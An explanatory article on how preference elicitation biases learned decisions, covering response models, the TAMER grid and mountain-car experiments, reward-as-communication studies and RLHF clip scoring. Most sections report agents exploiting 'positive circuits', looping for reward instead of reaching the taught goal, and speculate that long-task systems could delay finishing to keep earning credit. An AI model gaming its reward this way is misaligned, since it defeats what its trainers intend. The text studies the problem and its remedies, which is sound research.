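# How the way a system asks about preferences can bias its decisions

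## What is preference elicitation, and how can it bias a decision?

Preference elicitation means getting information about what a person wants by asking for a response, so that a system can decide or act for them. A film service does it when it asks a new customer to rate ten films. A company also does it when it pays people to say which of two chatbot replies is better and then trains the chatbot on their choices.

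Systems ask about preferences because they cannot observe what people want. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) begins with an imaginary recommender that knows exactly how much each user would value each item, so it can simply give every user the item they would value most. A real recommender has only estimates, which it has to improve by asking users or by trying things out and watching what happens. Asking helps only if people want different things, since otherwise one policy could serve everyone. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) examined preferences over policies for prioritising COVID-19 patients and found them diverse enough to make asking worthwhile. In robotics, designers also try to learn a reward function (a rule that gives a number to each action in each situation) from people, because they often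 struggle to write one that reliably leads to the behaviour they want.

The questions come in several forms. With direct reward, a person watches an agent act and sends it positive or negative signals. In the set-up studied in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014), the person can send signals by keyboard, mouse or voice, and the agent receives each one as a number with a time stamp. With a rating, a person scores one item or one stretch of behaviour. The experiments in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) use a scale from 1 to 10. With a pairwise comparison, a person sees two things and says which is better. Designers like comparisons partly because they assume that people find relative judgements easier than absolute scores. Comparisons now dominate reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains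 a system on a reward learned from people's judgements. According to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), people often take RLHF to mean only learning from pairwise preferences.

Two more forms are common in shopping and decision aids. A trade-off question asks the user to weigh one attribute against another, such as salary against holidays. In a critique, the user responds to a suggestion, for example by asking for something similar but cheaper. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012) survey both in *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* and point out how badly some of these questions fit the way people think. For example, hardly anyone can say with confidence that they like 30 days of holiday 2.5 times as much as 28, though almost anyone can say they prefer more holiday to less.

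### From a wish to a decision

All these forms follow the same steps. Let u be the person's latent preference, meaning the ranking or utility that the theory assumes the person holds before anyone asks (some psychologists doubt that there always is one). The system asks a question q, and the person gives an answer r, drawn from a probability distribution P(r | q, u). We use a distribution because the same person may answer the same question differently on different days, and we include q because the question itself may affect the answer.

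The system does not know P. It has a response model, P̂(r | q, u), which is its designers' assumption about how a preference produces an answer. It works backwards through that assumption from the answers to an estimate û, and then picks the option x̂ that û ranks highest:

u and q → r, drawn from P(r | q, u) → û, inferred from r using P̂ → x̂ = the option with the highest û

Suppose a person is choosing between two flats, each scored from 0 to 1 on cost and commute, with higher scores better. Flat A scores 0.9 on cost and 0.3 on commute, and flat B scores 0.5 and 0.8. The person's utility is a weighted sum of the two scores, with weight w on cost and 1 − w on commute. This person cares about both equally, so w = 0.5, which makes flat A worth 0.60 and flat B worth 0.65. The person should get B, and the system only has to find out w.

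Most response models for comparisons have the same shape. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it in a general form, in which the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its value. For the flats it gives

P̂(B chosen) = exp(β·u(B)) / [exp(β·u(A)) + exp(β·u(B))]

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss. At β = 10 this person would pick B about 62% of the time. The system can then apply Bayes' rule: it multiplies its prior belief in each possible u by the probability that such a person would have given the observed answer, and rescales. If β is very large the answer turns into a hard constraint. The two flats tie when 0.3 + 0.6w = 0.8 − 0.3w, which is at w ≈ 0.556, so the answer "B" rules out every weight above that.

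Jeon and colleagues' main claim is that this formula covers far more than comparisons. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the system can treat the act as a choice between two courses of events. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses the formula for demonstrations, comparisons and the off switch.

### Where bias enters

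Elicitation bias is a systematic change in the final decision that comes from how a system asked about preferences or interpreted the answers. It can enter through the answers people give, how the system interprets them, or which questions it asks.

A question biases the answer when it shifts P(r | q, u) in one direction while u stays the same. *Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces* (2017) had people set budget figures with sliders that started at the estimated 2016 budget. On every item, the largest cluster of answers was at the starting value, which could systematically bias the medians, according to the paper. People also gave each item an importance weight, with 5 as the default. They rarely lowered a weight and mostly raised others, which made their priorities look more balanced than their other answers implied. Suppose the person looking for a flat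 is given a slider that starts well towards cost, and they stop dragging it at 0.6. Flat A then scores 0.66 and flat B scores 0.62, so the system picks A, although the person's wishes have not changed.

A system can also misread a sincere answer. Say a person whose true weight on cost is 0.52 rates the importance of cost at 9 and of commute at 7, meaning only that cost matters somewhat more. A system that takes those ratings as proportions divides 9 by 16, gets 0.5625, and picks A, although the person would have been better off with B. This is an example of misspecification, a mismatch between the model a system fits and the way people form preferences or answers. Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018), in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, give the starker example of a smoker who is trying to quit and failing. A system that assumes people act on their preferences,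 apart from occasional slips, will conclude that the smoker wants to smoke.

Even when people answer sincerely and the system models their responses correctly, its choice of questions can still bias the decision. Jeon and colleagues give an example in passing, in which a robot has to cross a room with a rug in it. A person compares two paths, one over the rug and one around it. Both paths end at the goal, so the answer gives information about the rug but not about the goal. Similarly, if the system only shows pairs of flats with equal commutes, the person will always pick the cheaper one, and those choices, read as hard constraints, fit any positive w. The estimate of w therefore stays at the system's starting guess. If that guess was 0.6, the system still chooses flat A for the person after a hundred truthful answers.

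Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2024), in *A First Look at Selection Bias in Preference Elicitation for Recommendation*, studied how questions are selected in a simulated recommender that asks new users about topics before it recommends items. Ignoring selection bias at the asking stage could worsen overrepresentation in the later recommendations, and methods designed to remove the bias reduced this effect. The researchers used a simulation because they found no public dataset that recorded such questions, so the size of the problem in deployed systems is hard to judge from this work.

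### Bias and noise

People often answer inconsistently, but inconsistent answers are not necessarily biased. In the flats example, suppose the person's stated weight follows a bell curve centred on the true 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A system that asks once will get a weight above 0.556, and so wrongly pick A, about 29% of the time. If it averages 25 answers with independent errors, the standard deviation of the average drops to 0.02 and the error rate falls to about 0.3%.

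If a slider or a leading phrase also shifts every answer by 0.1 towards cost, one answer leads to the wrong flat about 67% of the time, and the average of 25 answers does so about 99% of the time. More data makes the system more confident in the wrong choice, and the spread of the answers would not reveal the shift.

A shift in the estimate does not always change the decision. If the question had moved the weight only from 0.5 to 0.54, flat B would still have won. The effect of a distortion depends on how close the person's weight already is to the point where the decision switches, so the same slider may change the outcome for some users and not others.

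Systems that learn from people have often accounted for random error but not for bias. Lyngs and colleagues write that methods for inferring goals from behaviour commonly assume people decide optimally apart from random error. They object that real decisions deviate from the optimum in systematic ways. Simulated feedback often leaves out bias too. An early RLHF study by Christiano and colleagues (2017) allowed for human error by randomly flipping a fixed 10% of comparison labels, which weakens the signal without favouring either side.

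*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that errors in real RLHF data lean in one direction. It found systematic inconsistency in two datasets of human judgements. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If those annotators had only added scatter around the same average, removing them should have left the mean roughly unchanged. The result does not establish that the remaining answers are closer to what anyone wants, since the removed annotators may also have held different views.

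### Two tests

The direct test for bias is to compare the system's choice x̂ with x*, the option with the highest u, and measure the loss u(x*) − u(x̂). For the person who gets flat A instead of B, the loss is 0.05. If the loss keeps appearing in the same direction however many answers the system collects, it is bias. This test only works in made-up examples, because in practice nobody has u to compare with.

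One way round this is to measure the same preference by two methods that should agree. This relies on the principle that a person's ranking of options should not depend on the method used to elicit it, which Slovic calls procedure invariance in *The Construction of Preference*. He also reports an experiment he ran with Tversky and Sattath that is close to a real version of the flats example. People considered two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose between them, 67% chose the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same two programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive.

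The experimenters could infer a choice from that figure. If someone wrote that the programme that saved more lives would match the other at a price below its actual $55 million, that person should prefer the cheaper programme when the price is $55 million. Only 4% of the inferred choices favoured the programme that saved more lives. The gap between 67% and 4% is far too wide to blame on careless answers. Slovic's explanation is that people give the most important attribute, here lives, more weight when they choose than when they match values, which means the form of the question changed w from the flats example.

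This test can be used almost anywhere because it needs no access to u. But disagreement only shows that at least one of the procedures is off. Slovic discusses people who put a higher price on one gamble but choose another, and he does not treat the choice as the true preference and the price as the error. Agreement can also mislead, because two procedures may share a bias. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". That person's answers will be consistent, but they won't measure what the designers intended.

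Experimenters can instead assign people a u. Knox and Stone told their trainers which task to teach. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people a delivery game, including how much each kind of object and terrain was worth, and then asked which of two routes they preferred. The learning algorithm never saw those values, but the experimenters knew them and could measure how far off the algorithm ended up. Assigning goals makes these experiments somewhat less realistic, because an assigned goal is clear and complete in a way that a person's own wishes often are not. The experiments therefore isolate what goes wrong between a settled preference and a decision, and provide little evidence about preferences that are still half-formed.

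Both experiments use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. At each step the agent is in a state s, such as a square on a grid, and takes an action a, such as moving left. The agent then receives a reward, a number given by the function R(s, a), and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the weighted sum of rewards over time, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where R₀ is the reward at the current step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0 the agent is myopic, meaning that only the immediate reward counts. At γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one, and at γ = 1 it counts in full.

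When the task is assigned, distance from u can be measured numerically. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues calculated the learned policy's return under the true reward function, then rescaled it so that acting at random scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1. They counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal. Knox and Stone similarly distinguish between how well an agent maximises the reward it learned from its trainer and how well it performs the task the trainer meant to teach. In many of their experiments, an agent maximised the learned reward well but performed the intended task badly.

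## Why did agents that maximised human reward avoid the goal they were taught?

In Knox and Stone's main experiments, people watched a simulated robot move around a grid and tried to teach it to reach some water as fast as possible, pressing one key to reward it and another to punish it. When the learning algorithm counted only immediate reward, the robots usually learned the route. When it also counted future reward, many of them never reached the water, and those that failed had received a larger share of positive reward than those that succeeded. The trainers were trying to help and the algorithm did maximise the reward they gave, but the way it interpreted that reward caused the failures.

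### From key presses to behaviour

The experiments build on TAMER, a framework for training an agent from a person's reward (Knox and Stone, 2009, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*). TAMER works in three steps.

The explanation starts with credit assignment, which means working out which action each key press was about. People need time to react, so a press usually refers to something that happened a moment earlier. TAMER divides the reward from each press among the agent's recent actions, in proportion to the probability that the trainer was responding to each one. In the grid experiments each action lasted about 0.8 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that any reaction time between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds was equally likely. If a trainer presses the reward key 0.2 seconds after the robot begins a new action, four fifths of the possible reaction times would mean the trainer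 was responding to the previous action, so that action gets 0.8 of the reward and the new one gets 0.2.

TAMER then uses regression, which means it fits a function that predicts a number from examples. The examples are past actions and the total reward attached to each, and the fitted model, R̂_H(s, a), predicts how much reward the trainer would give for action a in state s. In the grid, feedback about one square also slightly changed the predictions for neighbouring squares. Newer feedback counts for more because Knox and Stone expected trainers' standards to change during a session.

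Finally, the agent acts greedily. In each state it takes the action with the highest predicted reward:

a = argmax over a of R̂_H(s, a)

Choosing actions by their immediate reward alone is reinforcement learning with a discount factor (γ) of 0. This makes sense if the trainer has already considered the consequences, so that the reward is a full assessment of the action. It also makes the problem much easier, because predicting a reward from examples is simpler than working out long-run value.

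The drawback is that the trainer has to micromanage. A greedy agent can learn what to do in each square, but it can't learn that the goal is to reach the water, so it can't find another route if the usual one is blocked. An agent that plans ahead could in principle need much less teaching, because the trainer could reward it for reaching the water and leave it to find the way.

Knox and Stone therefore built VI-TAMER, which keeps TAMER's credit assignment and regression but replaces the greedy choice with planning. The "VI" stands for value iteration, a standard method for calculating how much reward an agent can expect in the long run from each state. The agent has a map of where each action leads, and it repeatedly updates the value V of every state:

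V(s) ← max over a of [R̂_H(s, a) + γ·V(s′)]

Here s′ is the state that action a leads to. (If an action can lead to several states, the formula uses their average value, weighted by probability.) The agent then takes the action with the largest bracketed value. The grid had only 30 squares, and the algorithm updated all of them about 40 times per action, so the agent's behaviour caught up with new feedback within a few actions. Knox and Stone wanted this speed so that, if a VI-TAMER agent did badly at the task, they could rule out poor reward maximisation as the cause.

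The agent's learning objective is to maximise the discounted sum of R̂_H. The trainer's task objective is to get the robot to the water quickly, and the agent never has access to it. The designer has to choose a learning objective that produces good performance on the task, given the rewards that people actually give. A large part of this is choosing the discount factor γ, which is also a choice about part of the response model. With γ = 0, the agent treats a reward as meaning "that was the right thing to do", whereas with γ near 1 it treats rewards more like money, to be accumulated as much as possible. The trainers only knew that one key was for reward and the other for punishment, and that pressing faster sent a stronger signal.

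### Generous trainers

People who train agents this way tend to give more reward than punishment, which Knox and Stone call reward positivity. They cite a 2008 study by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal in which 69.8% of the signals were positive. Even in the first quarter of training, when the agents were generally at their worst, 16 of the 18 trainers gave more positive signals than negative.

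Knox and Stone found the same thing in their own earlier data, which covered 27 people training agents to play Tetris and 19 training agents on mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it can reach the top of one. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave mostly positive reward even though their agents could not clear ten lines in a game.

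This generosity is harmless when γ = 0. A greedy agent compares only the actions available in its current state, so adding the same amount to every action's reward doesn't change which one is best. An agent that plans ahead also compares courses of action of different lengths, and a generous trainer makes the longer ones look better.

How much this matters depends on what happens when the agent reaches the goal. In an episodic task, reaching the goal ends the episode. A new episode then begins, but the agent doesn't credit its earlier actions with any reward from the new episode, so it calculates as if reward stops at the goal.

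Suppose an agent is two steps from the goal and also next to a loop, such as a ring of squares it can walk around. The trainer has been mildly encouraging, and the loop pays an average of 0.5 per step. The two steps to the goal pay 1 and then 5. If the agent walks around the loop forever, its return is

0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5 / (1 − γ)

and if it goes to the goal its return is 1 + 5γ. At γ = 0.99 the loop is worth 50 and the goal is worth 5.95, so the agent loops. At γ = 0.7 the loop is worth 1.67 and the goal is worth 4.5, so it goes to the goal. The switch comes at about γ = 0.91.

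Knox and Stone call a loop like this a positive circuit. The trainer could try to make reaching the goal more rewarding than the loop, but at γ = 0.99 the reward for the final step would have to exceed 49.5. Each key press gave a reward of 1, so that would take about fifty presses. At γ = 1 the loop's return is infinite, so no finite reward at the goal can exceed it. The trainer could also punish the agent until no loop had a positive total reward, but Knox and Stone suspected that people would find this very unnatural.

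Researchers who added extra rewards to speed up learning had already run into such loops in the 1990s. Knox and Stone connected the loops with people's generosity and with tasks that end at a goal. This connection also explained why projects that used human reward had chosen low values of γ, a habit nobody seemed to have noticed. Programmers who write the reward function themselves rarely set γ below 0.9, but earlier projects with human reward had used values such as 0.7 and 0.75, and TAMER used 0. One project did use 0.99, but its time steps lasted only five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13% of an immediate one.

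### Testing the explanation

Knox and Stone tested the idea in two experiments, which they first published in 2012 in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*.

The mountain-car experiment reused the 19 reward models that TAMER had learned from people in the earlier study and kept them fixed. A reinforcement learning algorithm then tried to maximise the reward from each model at 15 values of γ. Each attempt ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, with the car using all 400 steps every time. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the models led to the same result.

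With all 19 models, the agent collected more predicted reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents at γ = 1, and each kept driving its car around roughly the same circuit. This is a clear case of elicitation bias, because people's answers stayed the same and only the system's interpretation of them changed.

Knox and Stone caution that the trainers had originally worked with greedy agents and had probably adapted to them. Someone who could see an agent going round in circles might have given different rewards. In the grid experiment, therefore, people trained VI-TAMER agents live, and each agent trained with the γ that the researchers were testing.

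The researchers recruited trainers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and promised a 25% bonus to those whose robots finished in the better half. They assigned each trainer one of five discount factors (0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1). Training stopped when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. The shortest route to the water took 19 steps. After removing unusable records, the researchers had 42 trainers left.

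Success fell as γ rose. Significantly more robots reached the water all five times at γ = 0 than at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006). The difference between 0 and 0.9 was also significant, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not. The experiment had only 7 to 10 trainers per setting, so it shows the direction of the effect much better than its size.

The pattern of rewards fits the explanation well. At each value of γ, every robot that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of positive to negative reward than any robot that did. The ratio separating the two groups fell as γ rose, so trainers could give proportionally less positive reward before the robot failed to reach the water. Some trainers seem to have noticed. One in the γ = 0.9 group wrote that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." At γ = 0 every trainer gave more positive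 than negative reward, whereas at 0.99 and 1 most trainers gave more negative reward.

Adapting in this way was often not enough. The grid was small enough for Knox and Stone to check each learned reward model for loops with a positive total reward, and they found at least one in 35 of the 42 models. (Their summaries elsewhere give other percentages, but this is the count in the results.) Half of the trainers who had given mostly negative reward had still created a positive loop. The seven trainers who avoided one had all given less than 0.63 units of positive reward for each unit of negative reward.

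### Letting the reward continue

Knox and Stone rejected the fix of making every reward negative, for example by subtracting a constant. This would give the agent an incentive to finish as soon as possible, which only works if every way of ending the task is good. If a robot can also end the episode by falling into a pit that is closer than the goal, constant negative reward teaches it to jump in.

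They made the task continuing instead, a remedy they first reported in 2013 in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*. In a continuing task, the reward does not stop at the goal. The robot still moves back to the start when it reaches the water, but the algorithm now treats this as an ordinary step and counts the rewards that come afterwards. This changes only how the agent counts rewards, so the trainer still watches the same robot in the same grid.

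To see why this helps, suppose a trainer is more generous by a constant amount c on every step. If an episode ends after n steps, the agent's return goes up by

c + γc + … + γⁿ⁻¹c = c(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)

which is larger when n is larger, so the agent gains by taking longer. In a continuing task there is no last step, and the return goes up by c / (1 − γ) whatever the agent does. Every policy gains the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

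In the earlier example with the loop that gives a reward of 0.5 per step, suppose the agent is two steps from the goal and also restarts there. In the continuing version, it can collect the rewards of 1 and 5 repeatedly.

| Return from | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Walking around the loop | 1.67 | 50 |
| Reaching the goal, episodic task | 4.5 | 5.95 |
| Reaching the goal repeatedly, continuing task | 8.82 | 299 |

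At γ = 0.99, the goal now has a much higher return than the loop, so the agent goes to the goal. If the trainer added 10 to every reward, both continuing returns would rise by 1,000 and the gap would stay the same. In the episodic version, however, subtracting 1 from every reward would lower the loop's return from 50 to −50 and leave the goal's at 3.96, so the agent would choose the goal instead of the loop.

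The remedy works when the trainer is equally generous about all behaviour, but not when the trainer is especially generous about the loop. If the trainer gave a reward of 4 for each step in the loop, the total discounted reward would be 400 at γ = 0.99, and the agent would stay there even in a continuing task.

Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment with the continuing version and more people (107 after filtering). Success rates were now similar for every γ below 1, and γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. Agents did somewhat worse at γ = 1, which the experiment included for comparison even though returns in a continuing task can then be infinite. The link between generosity and failure also disappeared. For γ of 0.9 or less, more successful agents tended to have received more positive reward, as one would naively expect. According to Knox and Stone, this was the first time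 anyone had successfully trained a far-sighted agent with live human reward.

If agents do equally well with γ = 0 and γ = 0.99, the larger value has no obvious advantage. Knox and Stone ran two further tests to see whether the far-sighted agents had learned something about the goal itself, using only agents that had learned the original task. They first placed each agent in ten squares off the best route, some of which it might never have visited, and gave it 100 steps to reach the water. Of the 19 successful agents with γ = 0.99, 18 reached it from all ten squares, and agents with lower γ did so less often. Some of this difference may be due to how often the agents had visited those squares during training.

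The other test blocked the best route just before the water. Nine of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99 found another way. Only one of 14 did at γ = 0.9 and one of 12 at γ = 1, and none did at lower values. So planning ahead let some agents learn the purpose of the task from their trainers' rewards, but even in the best group, slightly more than half failed when the route changed.

### Where the remedy falls short

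VI-TAMER updates the value of every state many times between actions, which is practical for 30 squares but not for most real problems. Many common algorithms mainly update states that the agent can reach soon from its current state. Knox and Stone call this local bias. They built a version of their algorithm with this bias, which simulated possible 40-step routes from the agent's current square.

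With γ = 0.99 and a continuing task, this version's agents took an average of 272 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 93 for ordinary VI-TAMER. Making the task continuing also no longer clearly improved overall performance.

The likely cause is again that people give mostly positive reward. The agent assumes a value of 0 for any state it knows nothing about, so familiar squares soon look better than unfamiliar ones, and it stays near them. It then never gets close to the water, so the trainer has no chance to reward it there. Starting the agent with optimistic values for unknown states would push it to explore, but it would then spend a long time doing things the trainer had just discouraged, and would seem to ignore the trainer.

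Results were slightly more encouraging in the mountain car task. Knox and Stone reran the 19 frozen reward models with another locally biased algorithm in a continuing version of the task. For every γ from 0.3 up, performance was better than in the episodic version, and at γ = 0.99 the car needed about 153 fewer steps per attempt. The change only reduced the problem, since performance was still especially poor above γ = 0.9.

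A final experiment added a failure state to the grid, a black pit closer to the start than the water was. With ordinary VI-TAMER and γ = 0.99, agents in the continuing version beat those in the episodic version on all three measures of success. In the episodic version, though, a larger share of locally biased agents than VI-TAMER agents reached the water at least ten times during training. Knox and Stone suspect that the locally biased agents were too poor at maximising reward to find the positive circuits. If so, making an agent better at maximising reward can make it less useful to its trainer when the learning objective is wrong.

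### Reward as a message

Knox and Stone's explanation starts from how much positive reward people give. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) argue instead that people use reward to tell the learner which actions are right, and don't think of it as something for the learner to collect.

Their example is an owner who wants a dog to walk along a path to the house and gives it a biscuit for each step in the right direction. A dog that takes a biscuit to mean "yes, this way" will end up in the house, but one that only wants biscuits should walk forward, go back, and walk forward again. Even without especially generous rewards, the owner has created a positive circuit, which Ho and colleagues call a positive reward cycle.

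They wrote both kinds of learner as formal models. The reward maximiser works like the agents above. The other learner tries to infer the behaviour the teacher has in mind, π*, from the history h of actions and feedback, using Bayes' rule:

P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

Here each f is the feedback for action a in state s. Suppose the learner assumes that teachers reward 90% of correct actions and 10% of incorrect ones. A single reward for an action then makes any target behaviour that includes it nine times more likely, relative to one that does not. Further rewards for the same action make the learner more confident, but give it no reason to repeat the action.

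In the first experiment, 39 people gave feedback on 24 separate moves in a nine-square garden, each made by a different virtual dog. The feedback ranged from a mild electric shock, through scolding, nothing and praise, to a few treats. The researchers also asked each person which sequences of rewards and punishments a dog would find worthwhile overall. They used the answers to identify loops of moves that the person's own feedback made worthwhile, and found at least one for 36 of the 39 people.

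The average feedback in this experiment was almost exactly zero, so people can create positive circuits without giving more reward than punishment. The problem would therefore not go away if people became less generous on average. This does not really contradict the finding that trainers are generous, because Ho and colleagues showed every possible move once, including all the bad ones, whereas a trainer in a live session responds only to what the agent does.

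One worry about this experiment is that praise and scolding, unlike biscuits and shocks, are already forms of communication. Ho and colleagues repeated it with 80 new people, half of whom could use only physical feedback (shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits) and half only verbal feedback. Of the 40 people using the physical scale, 36 created a positive circuit, as did 35 of the 40 using the verbal one.

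People might still learn to stop rewarding the intermediate steps once the learner has mastered them, as a good animal trainer might. The evidence is mixed. In one experiment, people trained a dog programmed to improve regardless of the feedback it got. When the dog then walked around a six-step loop, people still gave it a positive total reward on average. In a longer version, the dog performed perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop, and by then the average total was no longer clearly different from zero. People were still rewarding individual correct steps, so other loops may still have earned a positive total.

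The most direct test used learners that actually responded to feedback. Ho and colleagues ran three experiments with 180 people each, two with virtual dogs and one with a virtual child. Some people taught a learner that inferred their intentions, and others taught one that maximised reward. People could teach the whole task to the learners that inferred intentions. They taught the reward maximisers to stay on the path but generally failed to get them into the house. In simulations, however, a teacher who rewarded only the final step and punished mistakes could teach the task to every kind of learner, including reward maximisers.

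People also showed no sign of cutting their rewards for correct steps when a reward maximiser exploited them. This seems to conflict with the grid experiment, where trainers gave far-sighted agents more negative reward, but the two studies measured different things. Ho and colleagues measured how much reward people gave for the same correct steps, while Knox and Stone measured the overall ratio of reward to punishment, which can fall just because an agent makes more mistakes and its trainer punishes them.

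On balance, Ho and colleagues have the better account of what people are doing, because it explains why positive circuits appear even when rewards and punishments cancel out. It also helps explain why Knox and Stone's solutions work. A greedy agent with γ = 0 treats each reward as a label on an action, which is close to what the trainer intends. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, place this approach in a wider family of methods that treat feedback as direct information about an action's value, and trace it back to work from 1994. Other algorithms go further and treat feedback as a comment on the agent's current policy.

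A continuing task can work for a similar reason. Suppose the trainer gives 1 for every correct action and −1 for every incorrect one. In an episodic task, the agent may accept a few punishments to keep collecting rewards. In a continuing task, the most it can earn is 1 on every step, which requires always acting correctly.

But not everyone gives feedback like this. In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, 15 of the 39 people broadly rewarded correct actions and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any move onto the path, including moves in the wrong direction. With that kind of feedback, pacing back and forth on the path can earn as much reward as going into the house, so making the task continuing would not necessarily help. Ho and colleagues ended each day's training when the learner reached the house, so they did not test whether it would.

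### What designers should do

Knox and Stone recommend that if a trainer might want to teach a task with a goal, the agent should either learn with a low γ or treat the task as continuing. For practical applications they favour the low γ, because any sizable problem will probably need a locally biased algorithm. They consider the continuing approach more promising for research, because only far-sighted agents can learn what a task is for.

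The researchers always used two keys worth 1 and −1, and did not test other ways of giving reward or turning a signal into a number. They also did not vary the instructions, which told people to use "reward and punishment" and compared the job to training a dog. They caution that changing any of these, or the task or the algorithm, might produce qualitatively different results. For example, a trainer who knew that the agent was adding up points might well have saved them for the end. This gap is significant here because the question is how the form of a request changes the answer. The experiments show that the same feedback can lead to opposite behaviour under different values of γ, but they provide little evidence about how to ask for better feedback.

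The results apply only partly to current methods for training language models. Most RLHF uses comparisons, which cannot show how generous a person is in general. In the standard response model, adding the same amount to the value of both options does not change the probability of choosing either one. For example, if a person compares two ten-step clips and the model scores each clip by adding up its rewards, an extra reward of 1 per step adds 10 to both scores and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

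This does not entirely remove the problem. The comparisons don't determine the constant, so some other part of the training procedure has to set it. In an episodic task with a high γ, that arbitrary constant could determine whether the agent finishes or keeps going. What people have in mind when they compare two clips also matters, and Knox later studied this.

To exploit a positive circuit, an agent must also be able to keep collecting reward by putting off the end of its task. A chatbot that gets a single score for a whole reply has no loop to exploit, however generous the scorer is. The risk is greater for a system that works through a long task and earns credit for each sign of progress. If finishing the task ends the credit, the system is in much the same position as the robot next to the water. That argument rests on the arithmetic, though, and the experiments behind it used a 30-square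 grid, a car between two hills and a nine-square garden.

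## How does the wording of a comparison change the reward a system learns?

Someone comparing two clips of an agent's behaviour can judge what the agent gained in each clip or how well it acted, and these standards sometimes favour different clips. Most systems that learn from comparisons assume that people judge by gains, but the best evidence suggests that people lean towards judging how well the agent acted. Because of this mismatch, a system can learn a reward function that nobody intended.

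The wording of the question can change which of the two standards people use. In a small experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked some people which path had "better immediate outcomes" and others which path they preferred. With the first wording, 65% of answers were consistent with judging by gains, compared with 55% with the second. Asking about "better decision-making" made no clear difference.

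### Learning from pairs of clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the usual method popular. They showed people pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. The system has a model r̂ that gives a reward to every step of behaviour. It uses those rewards to work out a score G for each clip, and then applies the response model from the flats example with β = 1, which simplifies to:

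P̂(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(G(B) − G(A)))

The probability that one clip is preferred over another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, each clip has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to 73%, and a lead of 5 raises it to 99.3%.

The system then adjusts r̂ to make people's actual answers as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons:

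loss(r̂) = −Σ [μ_A log P̂(A preferred) + μ_B log P̂(B preferred)]

If the person chose A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0. If they called it a tie, both are 0.5. The loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The person's answer adds 0.01 to the loss if the model gave it a 99% chance, and 4.6 if the model gave it a 1% chance.

This loss works with any way of scoring a clip. Christiano and colleagues added up the rewards inside the clip, which ignores where the agent started and ended up. Their results in Enduro, a racing game that gives points for overtaking, hinted that people judge clips differently. People tended to favour any progress towards passing another car, even though progress alone earns no points. The agent trained on their answers did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the game's real points.

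### Three ways to score a clip

The alternatives need two quantities from reinforcement learning. V*(s) is the return an agent can expect from state s if it acts as well as possible from then on. Q*(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and then acts as well as possible. With no discounting, the three scores use these formulas for a clip that runs from s_start to s_end:

- Partial return = r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …, the sum of the rewards in the clip
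- Change in expected return = partial return + V*(s_end) − V*(s_start)
- Regret = Σ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)], the amount lost through each action that was not the best one available

A higher partial return or change in expected return makes a clip better, and a higher regret makes it worse, so the response model negates regret.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 point for a coin it can collect once, and gains 50 points for reaching its goal, six moves away. In clip A, the van makes three moves away from the goal and picks up the coin. In clip B, it makes three moves towards the goal.

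| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Best return from the start | 50 − 6 = 44 | 50 − 6 = 44 |
| Best return from the end of the clip | 50 − 9 = 41 | 50 − 3 = 47 |
| Change in expected return | −2 + 41 − 44 = −5 | −3 + 47 − 44 = 0 |
| Regret | 5 | 0 |

If people judge by partial return, A has a 73% chance of being preferred. If they judge by regret, its chance is 0.7%.

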